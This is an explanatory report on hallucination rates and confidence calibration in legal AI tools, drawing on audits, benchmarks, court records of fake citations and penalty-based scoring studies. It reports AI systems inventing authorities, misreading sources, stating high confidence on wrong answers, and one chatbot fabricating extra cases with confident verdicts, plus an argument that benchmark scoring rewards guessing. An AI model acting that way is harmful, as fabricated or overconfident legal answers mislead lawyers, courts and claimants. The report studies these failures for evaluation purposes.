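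Finally, a product may fail to correct a false premise in the user's question. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI returned a real Virginia case by another judge, probably because the plaintiff was named William Luther.

A confidence score based on the probability that a model assigns to its answer may miss search errors, because that probability is conditional on the retrieved passages. If the search returns a repealed statute, for example, the probability may be high because the model copied the statute accurately. To warn of this error, the score would also have to reflect doubt about whether the search found the right law.

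### The 2024 audit of Lexis and Westlaw products

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and posted them on a public registry on 22 March 2024, before running the study, so that they could not later pick questions that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions on which appeals courts disagree. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The team pasted each question into the products by hand. They tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and OpenAI's GPT-4 in March and April, and the Westlaw product in late May.

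People with legal training first decided whether each answer was correct, counting a partly correct answer as correct if it contained nothing false. For correct answers, they then checked whether the cited sources supported the key claims. Answers that failed either check counted as hallucinations, while refusals and answers without sources counted as incomplete. A fourth grader, who saw only the written rules, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade on 85% of them. That is good agreement for legal work, but the label still sometimes depended on the grader.

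The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers and gives the share of hallucinations among the rest.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% | nearly half |

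GPT-4, which answered without a search tool, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more often than any of the three products. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mostly because it often didn't answer. It searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, and often found nothing to use. The answers that Westlaw's product and Ask Practical Law AI did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

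In selective prediction terms, Ask Practical Law AI had 38% coverage and an error rate of nearly 50% on the questions it covered, while Lexis+ AI had 82% coverage and an error rate of 21%. A product that declines often is therefore not necessarily declining the questions it would get wrong, and an agency that took refusals as a sign of caution would have ranked these two products in the wrong order.

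The products also failed in different ways. Magesh and colleagues compared each false answer with the documents the product had retrieved and judged what had contributed to the error. One answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause, as a share of false answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
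| Source did not apply (wrong place, court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's product often found useful documents but misread them, while Lexis+ AI more often retrieved the wrong ones. Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's product. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for errors.

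Questions with false premises caused few errors. Lexis+ AI, the Westlaw product and GPT-4 often corrected the user, and accuracy was higher on these questions than on any other kind. The result is uncertain because there were only 22 such questions, but it differs sharply from the earlier recall tests, in which GPT-4 readily described dissents that no judge had written.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and they say their percentages do not estimate how often lawyers get false answers across all real use. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. The sample is also small, so a rate of 17% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

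### Replies from the vendors and later tests

Before the audit, a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval cut hallucinations in the Westlaw product "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free" linked citations. The companies and the auditors partly disagree about what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis's promise covers only whether a link leads to a real document, so a product that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet it, even when the case was irrelevant to the question.

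LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the tests ended in April 2024. It announced that it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations were free of hallucination. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw product and granted it only after the team published its first results, so the Westlaw tests came a month later.

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, has since run two tests with law firms. The first, in February 2025, included Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, but it covered tasks such as summarising documents, not legal research. The second, in October 2025, compared three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on legal research. All four AI products scored higher than the lawyers overall, and ChatGPT scored close to the specialised products. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters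 took part in the second test, so it can't show whether their products have improved.

People still quote the old figures as if they were current. *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a June post from UNC Law Library, states in the present tense that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. The models in these products have changed several times since the spring of 2024, and the rates have probably changed too.

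### Errors by type of question and user

Researchers who can't inspect the commercial products can build their own. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analysed eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. The search methods were BM25, which ranks documents by shared keywords, and E5, which compares embeddings. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

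The study splits each answer into single factual claims and checks each one against the evidence. An answer counts as hallucinated if at least one claim lacks support. On the GDPR questions, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 20% for several systems, including GPT-5 with keyword search, to 48% for a small Llama model with embedding search. On the civil code, it ranged from 8% to 46%. GPT-5's rate rose from 20% to 36% on the GDPR and from 8% to 22% on the civil code when it used embedding search instead of keyword search.

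The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or whole answers. When GPT-4 used keyword search on the GDPR, about 3% of its claims lacked support, but 31% of its answers contained at least one such claim. The second figure is much higher because the average answer made 13.5 claims. If each claim has a 97.1% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that a whole answer is right is 0.971 to the power of 13.5, or about 67%. A product could therefore show "97% confidence" beside every claim and be well calibrated, even though a third of its answers contained an error. Readers need to know whether a confidence figure refers to a single claim or to the whole answer.

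Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. By their definitions, these claims are a subset of the unsupported claims counted in the broad rate, so the strict rate should never be higher. Yet for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% and the broad rate is 8.3%, and several other systems show the same reversal. This casts doubt on the lowest error rates.

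A second set of 142 questions, written by an independent legal expert, is a better test of how systems handle false premises, because the first set contained only 13 false-premise questions. One example from the study is a question about how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. On the expert's GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated in 31% of answers to false-premise questions and 16% of answers to general ones. For GPT-4 with embedding search, the rates were 12% and 0%. These results are less reassuring than those of the 2024 audit. The difference may come from the wording of the questions or from the systems, since vendors can add their own checks for mistaken premises.

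Das and colleagues conclude that the expert's questions confirm the pattern of the first set. That is true of the small Llama model, which did poorly on both, but the best system changed. On the civil code, GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate of faulty answers in the first set, at 8%, but its rate was 34% on the expert's questions. GPT-4 with embedding search stayed near 9% in both. An agency that chose its system from the first test would have gotten about four times as many faulty answers as it expected.

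The first set also labels each question with a type of user: a legal expert, a civil officer or a citizen. Laypeople's questions were much harder for the weaker models. With keyword search, the Llama model hallucinated in 26% of answers to experts' questions on the civil code and 80% of answers to citizens' questions. With the same search, GPT-5 hallucinated more often on experts' questions (12%) than on citizens' questions (3%). The citizens' questions are mostly about a single fact, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing, while the experts' questions are about how several conditions apply together. Laypeople therefore don't always get worse answers, and a calibration curve drawn from one group of users may not fit another.

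### Detecting real citations that do not support the claim

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested how well language models can tell whether a cited case supports the claim attached to it. The claims were explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that American lawyers put after a citation to say what the case decided, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". They had a model generate 849 notes that were supported by 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, then alter them to produce notes that the decisions contradicted and notes on which the decisions were silent. The finished set has 3,396 claims. The cited decision contradicts about half of them and is silent on a quarter.

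Seven models received the full text of the decision and one claim at a time. Their accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it did not address. Llama 3.3 accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims. A model can identify a contradiction from one conflicting passage, but to establish that a decision does not address a claim, it has to check the whole text without filling gaps from prior knowledge.

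Many of the claims that nearly every model got wrong show this second problem. In one example, the note described an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident with injuries. The decision gave only the section number of the offence, and most models marked the note as supported by using outside knowledge of what the section covers. The benchmark scores this as an error, but a supervising lawyer might well accept the note because the description is true. The error rates therefore include some answers that would do no harm.

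The mix of claims also differs from real filings, in which most citations support the point. Suppose a court checks 1,000 citations and 50 of them lack support. At the average rates for the seven models, the checker would flag 42 of the 50. It would also flag about 21 of the 950 supported citations, so a third of the warnings would be false alarms. That would still save a clerk a lot of reading. But the checker looks only at the cited decision, so it can pass a citation to a decision that a higher court has since overruled.

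### Equal error rates and opposite errors

Two systems can have the same error rate and still pose different risks. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) had four models extract 41 kinds of clause from 510 commercial contracts and compared the results with notes by legal experts. The task was contract review, but the measurement also applies to legal research. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the content wrong in 51.8% of the clauses it found, and the open model Qwen3-32B did so in 52.1%.

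GPT-5.2 added a condition that was not in the contract in 21% of its errors and left one out in about 5%. Qwen3-32B left one out in 24% and added one in about 4%. Yadav and Gurugubelli subtract the share of omissions from the share of additions to get an index, which is +0.16 for GPT-5.2 and −0.20 for Qwen3-32B. Most errors, between 62% and 71% depending on the model, concerned the scope of a clause and were not clearly additions or omissions.

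An invented condition is easier to catch than an omitted one because it appears in the text, where a reviewer can check it against the contract and strike it out. In a benefits office, a system that invents conditions would tend to turn away people who qualify, while one that omits them would tend to pay people who do not. A calibrated confidence of 48% would be accurate for both systems but would not show which error each tends to make.

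The error rate also varied with the type of clause. All four models were wrong on 65% to 74% of the clauses about obligations and amounts, but on 29% to 35% of those about dates. Llama 3.3 was the most accurate at deciding whether a clause was present, at 89%, but it missed more than half of the clauses that contained amounts, such as caps on liability. A model can score well on this task by often answering "not present", because most kinds of clause are absent from most contracts.

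The 52% figure is not comparable with the 17% to 33% in the audit of research products. A single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded all the extracted clauses under strict rules that count any missing exception as an error, and no human checked its grades. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B is probably too large for grading errors to explain, but the overall rate could be quite inaccurate.

### Confidence scores in commercial products

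None of these studies measured confidence, so the published audits cannot be used to calculate an expected calibration error or an AUROC for these products. Magesh and colleagues describe chat windows that return text, links and a list of retrieved documents, and mention no confidence score in any of the three products. They instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so that its answers would be as definite as those of the legal tools. This made the error rates easier to compare but removed any doubt the model might have expressed. Demir and Canbaz list tests that take uncertainty into account as future work.

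Users still see signals of reliability, such as the symbols LexisNexis and Westlaw use to show whether later courts have approved or overruled a case. In one test, Lexis+ AI stated that courts assess abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. The answer linked to a real decision that no court had overturned, and the link carried a positive symbol. The symbol was accurate for that decision, but the decision described the old standard, so a lawyer who took the symbol as a sign of confidence in the answer would have been misled.

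Outside researchers would find it hard to measure the confidence of these products because they have no access to their internal probabilities, and LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries. A vendor could measure agreement across ten runs of each question in an afternoon, but an outside researcher would have to paste 202 questions into three products ten times, making 6,060 entries in all. The team also noticed that the answers changed over the course of the study, particularly those from Lexis+ AI, so some disagreement between runs would come from software updates rather than the product's uncertainty.

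### False citations in court records

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, began collecting court decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025 because he found little data on how common the problem was. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes matters in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, but not mere allegations. On 19 October 2026 it listed 2,203 matters, and in 933 of them (42%) a party had misused a real authority. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

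The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023. Lawyers for an injured airline passenger used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated, with more false citations in them. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's entry for the case lists invented decisions, a false quotation and misdescribed decisions, so the 933 matters with a misused authority include some that also involve an invented one.

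Misdescribed cases are also harder to correct. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the head of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing did not appear in the cited decisions. In his correction, he deleted the quotation marks but did not fix what the filing said about those decisions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

The entries vary widely. In a 2023 appeal in Western Australia, the court found that a man without a lawyer had cited authorities that did not exist, but said only that he had "perhaps" had help from a program such as ChatGPT. In a Brazilian election case, an attorney filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT. Other lists use different criteria for inclusion. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by counting suspected as well as confirmed ones. Adding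 up national lists would therefore mix different kinds of cases.

### Why the count gives no error rate

An error rate is a number of errors divided by a number of attempts. The database supplies part of the first number and none of the second. An entry appears only after a chain of events:

recorded matters = filings written with AI × share with false material × share in which someone notices × share that a court discusses in a decision the database includes

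Only the count of 2,334 matters is known, so any estimate of the rate of false filings depends on assumptions about how many filings litigants made with AI and what share of the false ones were caught. If they made 100,000 and every false one was caught, the rate would be 2.3%. If they made ten million and a tenth of the false ones were caught, it would be 0.23%. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) calls an earlier count of 719 a drop in the ocean of American litigation, and adds that the cases courts fail to detect are what makes the problem dangerous. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

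The same gap affects comparisons between tools. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. This may mean that chatbots are less reliable than legal research products, or only that more people use them, especially people without a lawyer. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. According to the legal AI vendor Vaquill AI, 1,492 of the 2,184 matters listed on 10 October 2026 came from the United States, but Charlotin explains that American court information is easier to obtain.

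Trends are also hard to interpret. The count fell from 462 matters in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he may be right, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully, and judges may have stopped remarking on false citations because they no longer find them surprising. Part of the fall may disappear as more matters are added, since the latest quarters have had the least time for late additions. Between 10 October and 23 November the database grew by 150 matters but listed only 117 for the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier quarters.

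The recorded share of misused real authorities is probably too low, because opposing lawyers are less likely to notice them than invented cases. In the Colombian test without internet access, models cited real provisions that did not support the claim nearly thirty times as often as provisions that did not exist. That ratio does not apply directly to most court filings, which cite case law rather than the statutes used in the test, but it suggests that courts overlook many misused real authorities.

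Researchers who generate the citations themselves avoid these problems because they know how many they checked. This is why the ChatGPT study of more than 8,000 citations could report an error rate for each model. Court records are better evidence of what happens after an error, such as who pays and how the lawyer explains it. But they contain no confidence values, so they can't show whether a warning from the model would have prevented the filing.

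### Withdrawn judicial opinions

Judges have made the same errors. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer in the case had pointed out that the opinion attributed quotations to real decisions that did not contain them and misstated the outcomes of other cases. Neals later told Senator Chuck Grassley that a law school intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers, and that the opinion was issued before the usual review. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced a faulty order the same month and told Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft it.

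Charlotin makes an exception for judges and includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Fewer people are in a position to catch a judge's error. The opposing lawyer and the court can both check a brief, but a false citation in a judgment may stand unless a party reads it closely and is willing to tell the judge. In the New Jersey case, the false quotations were attributed to real decisions, so checking that the cited cases existed would not have exposed them.

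Both incidents are also relevant to plans to refer doubtful cases to a person. If an agency refers a case because a model's confidence was low, and the adjudicator's assistant then drafts the decision with a similar model, the draft may repeat the error that the referral was meant to catch.

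## Experiments that ask models how sure they are

Audits of legal research products have recorded errors but not confidence. The simplest way for an outsider to get a confidence figure from a product is to ask for one. Researchers have collected models' stated confidence on tens of thousands of general questions, but results for legal questions alone are hard to find. One of the few comes from a small audit of three chatbots on Indian contract law.

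### Sixty contract disputes

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave 60 short disputes to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and the free version of Perplexity, which searches the web before answering. They based the disputes on decided cases but removed names, dates and places to make landmark cases harder to recognise. They told each system to act as a senior jurist equal in rank to a judge of India's Supreme Court, and to give a definitive verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

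| Cases | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer and acceptance | 10 of 10 right | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Capacity, consent and formation | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Consideration and lawful object | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Discharge, frustration and restitution | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Damages and contract terms | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Specific relief and the 2018 amendments | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| All 60 cases | 53 (88.3%) | 46 (76.7%) | 41 (68.3%) |
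| Mean confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Wrong answers given at 9 or above | 4 (6.7%) | 9 (15.0%) | 19 (31.7%) |

The percentages in the last row are shares of all 60 cases, so they depend on how often a system errs and how high it scores its errors. ChatGPT gave a score of 9 or more to four of its seven wrong answers, Perplexity to nine of 14, and Meta AI to all 19. If an agency had sent every case scored below 9 to a person, it would have caught three of ChatGPT's errors, five of Perplexity's and none of Meta AI's. John and colleagues do not report how many right answers scored below 9, so readers cannot calculate an AUROC.

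If a score of 9 means 90%, ChatGPT was overconfident by about 6 percentage points, Perplexity by 11 and Meta AI by 23. With only 60 cases, ChatGPT's gap could easily be due to chance and Perplexity's is borderline, but Meta AI's is too large to be due to chance. But the prompt did not define the scale as a probability, so a 9 may only mean "very sure". John and colleagues present the figures as a count of high-confidence errors, not as a measurement of calibration.

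John and colleagues accept that their prompt, which asked for a definitive verdict from a senior judge, may also have pushed the systems toward high confidence. They used only one prompt, so the size of this effect is unknown. Framing can have a large effect on confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers to models either as their own or as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was as high as 60% when the answer appeared as the model's own but close to zero when it appeared as the user's.

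After the last case in the test, Meta AI invented 30 more disputes and gave each one a verdict, a legal authority and a high confidence score. It seems to have produced these scores by continuing a format, and it may have produced some of its scores on the real cases the same way.

### The ten cases on changed law

The paper bases its main claim on the last ten cases, which concern specific performance, a court order that makes a party carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Indian judges used to be able to choose whether to grant it, but a 2018 amendment made it the normal remedy, with exceptions. Accuracy on these cases was 70% for ChatGPT, 60% for Perplexity and 50% for Meta AI. John and colleagues describe this as a steep fall and suggest a cause they call "precedent overfitting", in which the large number of older judgments outweighs the newer statute.

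Each system got only one fewer case right in the amendment set than in the set on damages, and accuracy declines gradually through the whole table. With ten cases, a score of 70% has a margin of error of almost 30 percentage points either way. The amendment cases also came last, and Meta AI at least seems to have worked through the cases in order, so the length of the conversation may have contributed to the fall.

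Not all ten cases test the new rules. The paper labels one of them, on deadlines in property sales, as a control case under the 1872 Contract Act. Another, on the rights of later buyers, is based on a 1954 decision. The paper does not list which cases each system missed, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with the amendment.

One question was whether the amendment applies to contracts made before it. The Supreme Court had held in 2022 that it does not, but recalled that judgment in late 2024. To pass, an answer had to recognise that the law was unsettled. Meta AI treated it as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. Whether this should be marked wrong is debatable, because the prompt called for a definitive verdict, but Meta AI could have given one with a confidence score of 5. For an agency that wants to send contested questions to a judge, the score of 10 is a more serious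 fault than the verdict, although this is only one example.

The study did not isolate the proposed cause, and John and colleagues say they cannot establish it from outside the systems. Neither of the two errors they describe in detail clearly shows a system applying an old rule instead of the new statute. Meta AI missed that a recent judgment about the amendment had been recalled. Perplexity's error concerned a buyer who hired someone else to complete a deal without warning the seller, and then sued for the cost. The amended law requires 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity cited a seven-day period that does not exist. A better test would compare equally difficult questions on changed and unchanged rules, then supply the new statute in the prompt to see whether the errors disappear.

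### Law students and fake citations

The same paper reports a survey of 380 law students in India. About 79% said they had come across a fake case citation from an AI system, and 42% said this had happened several times. More than half (52.6%) said they only sometimes checked AI answers against a textbook or law report. Most (81.6%) knew that citing an invented case in an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings, but 71.1% had received no formal training on the ethical use of AI.

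When asked how often they checked citations, students who had come across several fake ones gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after a bad experience. Frequent checking could also be the reason some students had come across more fakes, since those who never check may have missed several. Asking the same students again a year later would help separate the two explanations.

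This was a convenience sample, because the researchers surveyed students they could reach instead of drawing names at random. It can show that many students have come across fake citations and suggest ideas to test, but it can't show what share of all Indian law students check their sources. John and colleagues point out that their sample of 380 is close to the 384 that a standard formula recommends for large populations. But that formula assumes a random sample, and a larger convenience sample would have the same problem.

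The survey also can't show whether high confidence scores make students less careful. None of its ten questions mentioned confidence, and the students did not see the answers from the 60 cases.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

General studies are much larger and show that a model's overconfidence depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, the newest from 2025, and registered their analysis plan in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on the harder tests and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. One of the hard tests used logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the models got 58.6% right. These puzzles require no knowledge of law, so the study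 doesn't test calibration on legal questions.

The team asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated how likely each guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the truth, which let the team vary the difficulty without changing the subject. The researchers calculated the true probabilities from official life tables. On average, the models stated a probability of 34.2% for a margin of one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, when the true figure was 92.0%. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but by less than the true probability did. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people.

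An agency therefore can't correct stated confidence by subtracting the average error. Taking 9 points off every score would leave the models overconfident on the one-year guesses, with 25% confidence and 10% accuracy, and more underconfident on the 20-year guesses. The agency would need separate corrections for easy and hard cases, and a way to tell them apart. Ranking guesses by stated confidence is more useful. The models were less confident on the harder guesses, so if the agency sent guesses below a set confidence to a person, more of the hard ones would be reviewed.

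The life-expectancy test is relevant to contested law because nobody can know when a particular person will die, and perhaps nobody can know how a divided bench will rule. Stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 for the five models that reason at length before answering, and at 0.48 for the other six. So stated confidence can reflect uncertainty that more knowledge would not remove. However, the models may have seen the life tables in training, and no similar table shows how often judges would disagree about a given dispute.

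*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. To find out why, the researchers edited one model's written reasoning. Removing the passages where it explored other answers or went back on a step raised its expected calibration error on trivia from 0.042 to 0.161, while removing the passage where it assessed its own confidence raised the error only to 0.063. A legal equivalent might be to have a model argue the other party's case before scoring its answer, but the study did not test this.

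On hard questions, better calibration did little to help models give higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones. On graduate-level questions outside mathematics, the reasoning models' AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.59, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. The model the researchers examined most closely rarely stated a confidence below 55%. Two of the question sets cover many academic subjects, including law, but the main results do not include separate figures for the legal questions.

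*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, none of them about law. The questions covered spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103.

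A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. The volunteer got only about 70% of the questions right, compared with 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had given every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy, the volunteer would have scored about 0.21 and Gemini 0.14. The volunteer's confidence therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's did. One person can't represent people in general, but the comparison suggests that a model's low Brier score may come more from its accuracy than from its ability to recognize its own errors.

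### Stated confidence on legal and professional questions

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested six open reasoning models on a general benchmark of 51,951 questions, of which 21,167 came from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The models' stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.279, the worst of the ten methods in the main comparison, and an AUROC of 0.603. Two versions of a program that read the model's full written reasoning, trained on other questions with known answers, did better. One had an AUROC of 0.672, and the other had a calibration error of 0.148. These figures are averages that weight the six datasets equally, so LegalBench counts for only a sixth of each.

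The models in that study have between 4 and 33 billion parameters, and small models tend to do badly when asked to state their confidence as a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied and professional subjects, which include law, medicine and accounting. The average AUROC, a measure of this separation, was 0.750 there, compared with 0.655 for formal reasoning. Cacioli suggests the reason is that professional questions often depend on a specific piece of knowledge that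 a model either has or lacks. Larger and newer models do better. On the professional subjects, GPT-5.4 reached 0.818 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.852.

This is encouraging for questions with a fixed answer, but it isn't specific to law. Cacioli found that subjects in the same group were no more alike than subjects in different groups, so the figure for law could be well above or below 0.750. Many of the individual figures are also based on few wrong answers, with a median of 20 per model in each group. A multiple-choice exam leaves out most of the questions on which lawyers disagree, because each item needs one correct option.

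Cacioli also shows that a newer model can improve its AUROC in two ways. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of Opus 4.1's high-confidence errors and lowered its confidence by about 8 points on those it still got wrong. Google's Gemma 4 corrected 83% of its predecessor's high-confidence errors but was almost as confident in the ones that remained. AUROC still rose from 0.565 to 0.771 between the two Google models, so a confidence threshold would separate Gemma 4's right answers from its wrong ones much better overall. But the threshold could still miss many of the remaining errors, because Gemma 4 stated an average confidence of 91% on the questions that it got wrong and its predecessor had got right.

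Most users never see a numerical confidence level and have to judge a model's certainty from its wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to MMLU questions were wrong overall, including 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. The overall figure for the largest Llama model in the study was 39%.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how decisive the language was in models' written reasoning on five datasets, including LegalBench. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters got 76% of the LegalBench questions right, and its language scored 0.67 for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. On a set of very hard expert questions, it got only 6% right, but its language scored 0.68. A lawyer who read its reasoning for signs of doubt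 would have learned almost nothing about which kind of question it could answer. QwQ-32B's decisiveness fell somewhat, from 0.62 on LegalBench to 0.55 on the hard set, but its accuracy fell from 82% to 11%.

### Acting on stated confidence

A model that states low confidence may still answer, even when an error is costly. The penalty experiment by Wang and colleagues makes this easy to check because the best decision follows from simple arithmetic. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *λ* points, and declining earns nothing. With confidence *c*, the expected score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*)*λ*, so answering pays only if

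*c* > *λ* / (1 + *λ*)

With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 91%, and with a penalty of 100 points, only if it is above 99%. On a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, so it should have declined most of them at these penalties, but its decisions matched the rule only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty, which is correct because a higher penalty does not make an answer less likely to be right.

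Applying the rule from outside the models reduced their losses, but on the hard questions every model still scored below zero, which is what a system that declined every question would have scored. Much of the gain therefore came from answering less often, and the answers that passed the threshold still lost points overall. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, at −0.004, partly because its average confidence was only 51% and few of its answers could pass the threshold. The three benchmarks covered expert questions, graduate-level science and school mathematics, and none was a legal benchmark.

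An agency should therefore have a program outside the model decide whether to refer a case, and should first check the model's scores against past cases from its own docket. The 91% threshold works only if answers with 91% confidence are right about 91% of the time. In the Indian audit, Meta AI gave scores of 9 or 10 to all 19 of its wrong answers, so even a correctly calculated threshold would have let most or all of them through.

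Asking a model whether it stands by an answer can't replace testing its confidence scores. Cacioli compared the MMLU results with an earlier test in which 20 of the same models had to keep or withdraw each answer. How well a model's decisions separated right answers from wrong ones did not correlate with how well its confidence scores did. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers in the earlier test, but its confidence scores on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the mismatch. Still, an agency that asked DeepSeek-R1 which decisions to withdraw might send nearly all of its correct ones to a person, while a threshold on the model's confidence scores could separate right decisions from wrong ones fairly well.

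## Experiments that remove the right answer or a needed fact

Most tests of legal AI use questions that have an answer. In practice, the right case may be missing from the search results, or a claimant may have left out the fact that decides the claim. The correct response is then to decline to answer. Researchers test for this by taking a question with a known answer and removing the correct option, part of the law or one of the facts. They count how often the model answers anyway. They also need to count how often it declines questions it could have answered, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on the first measure.

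### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring encourages models to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed score answers this way. Suppose a model takes a bar exam of 100 questions with four options each, and can answer 70 correctly but only guess at random on the other 30. If it declines those 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, it averages 77.5 points and more than 20 false answers. A developer who selects for the higher score will therefore favor the version that guesses.

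They propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. The penalty comes from reversing the break-even rule in the earlier penalty experiment. A confidence target of *t* gives a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*), or 3 points at a target of 75%. (The paper gives 2 points, but its formula gives 3.) At that target, each blind guess in the bar exam example would lose 2 points on average, so the model that guesses would score about 10 points and the one that declines would score 70.

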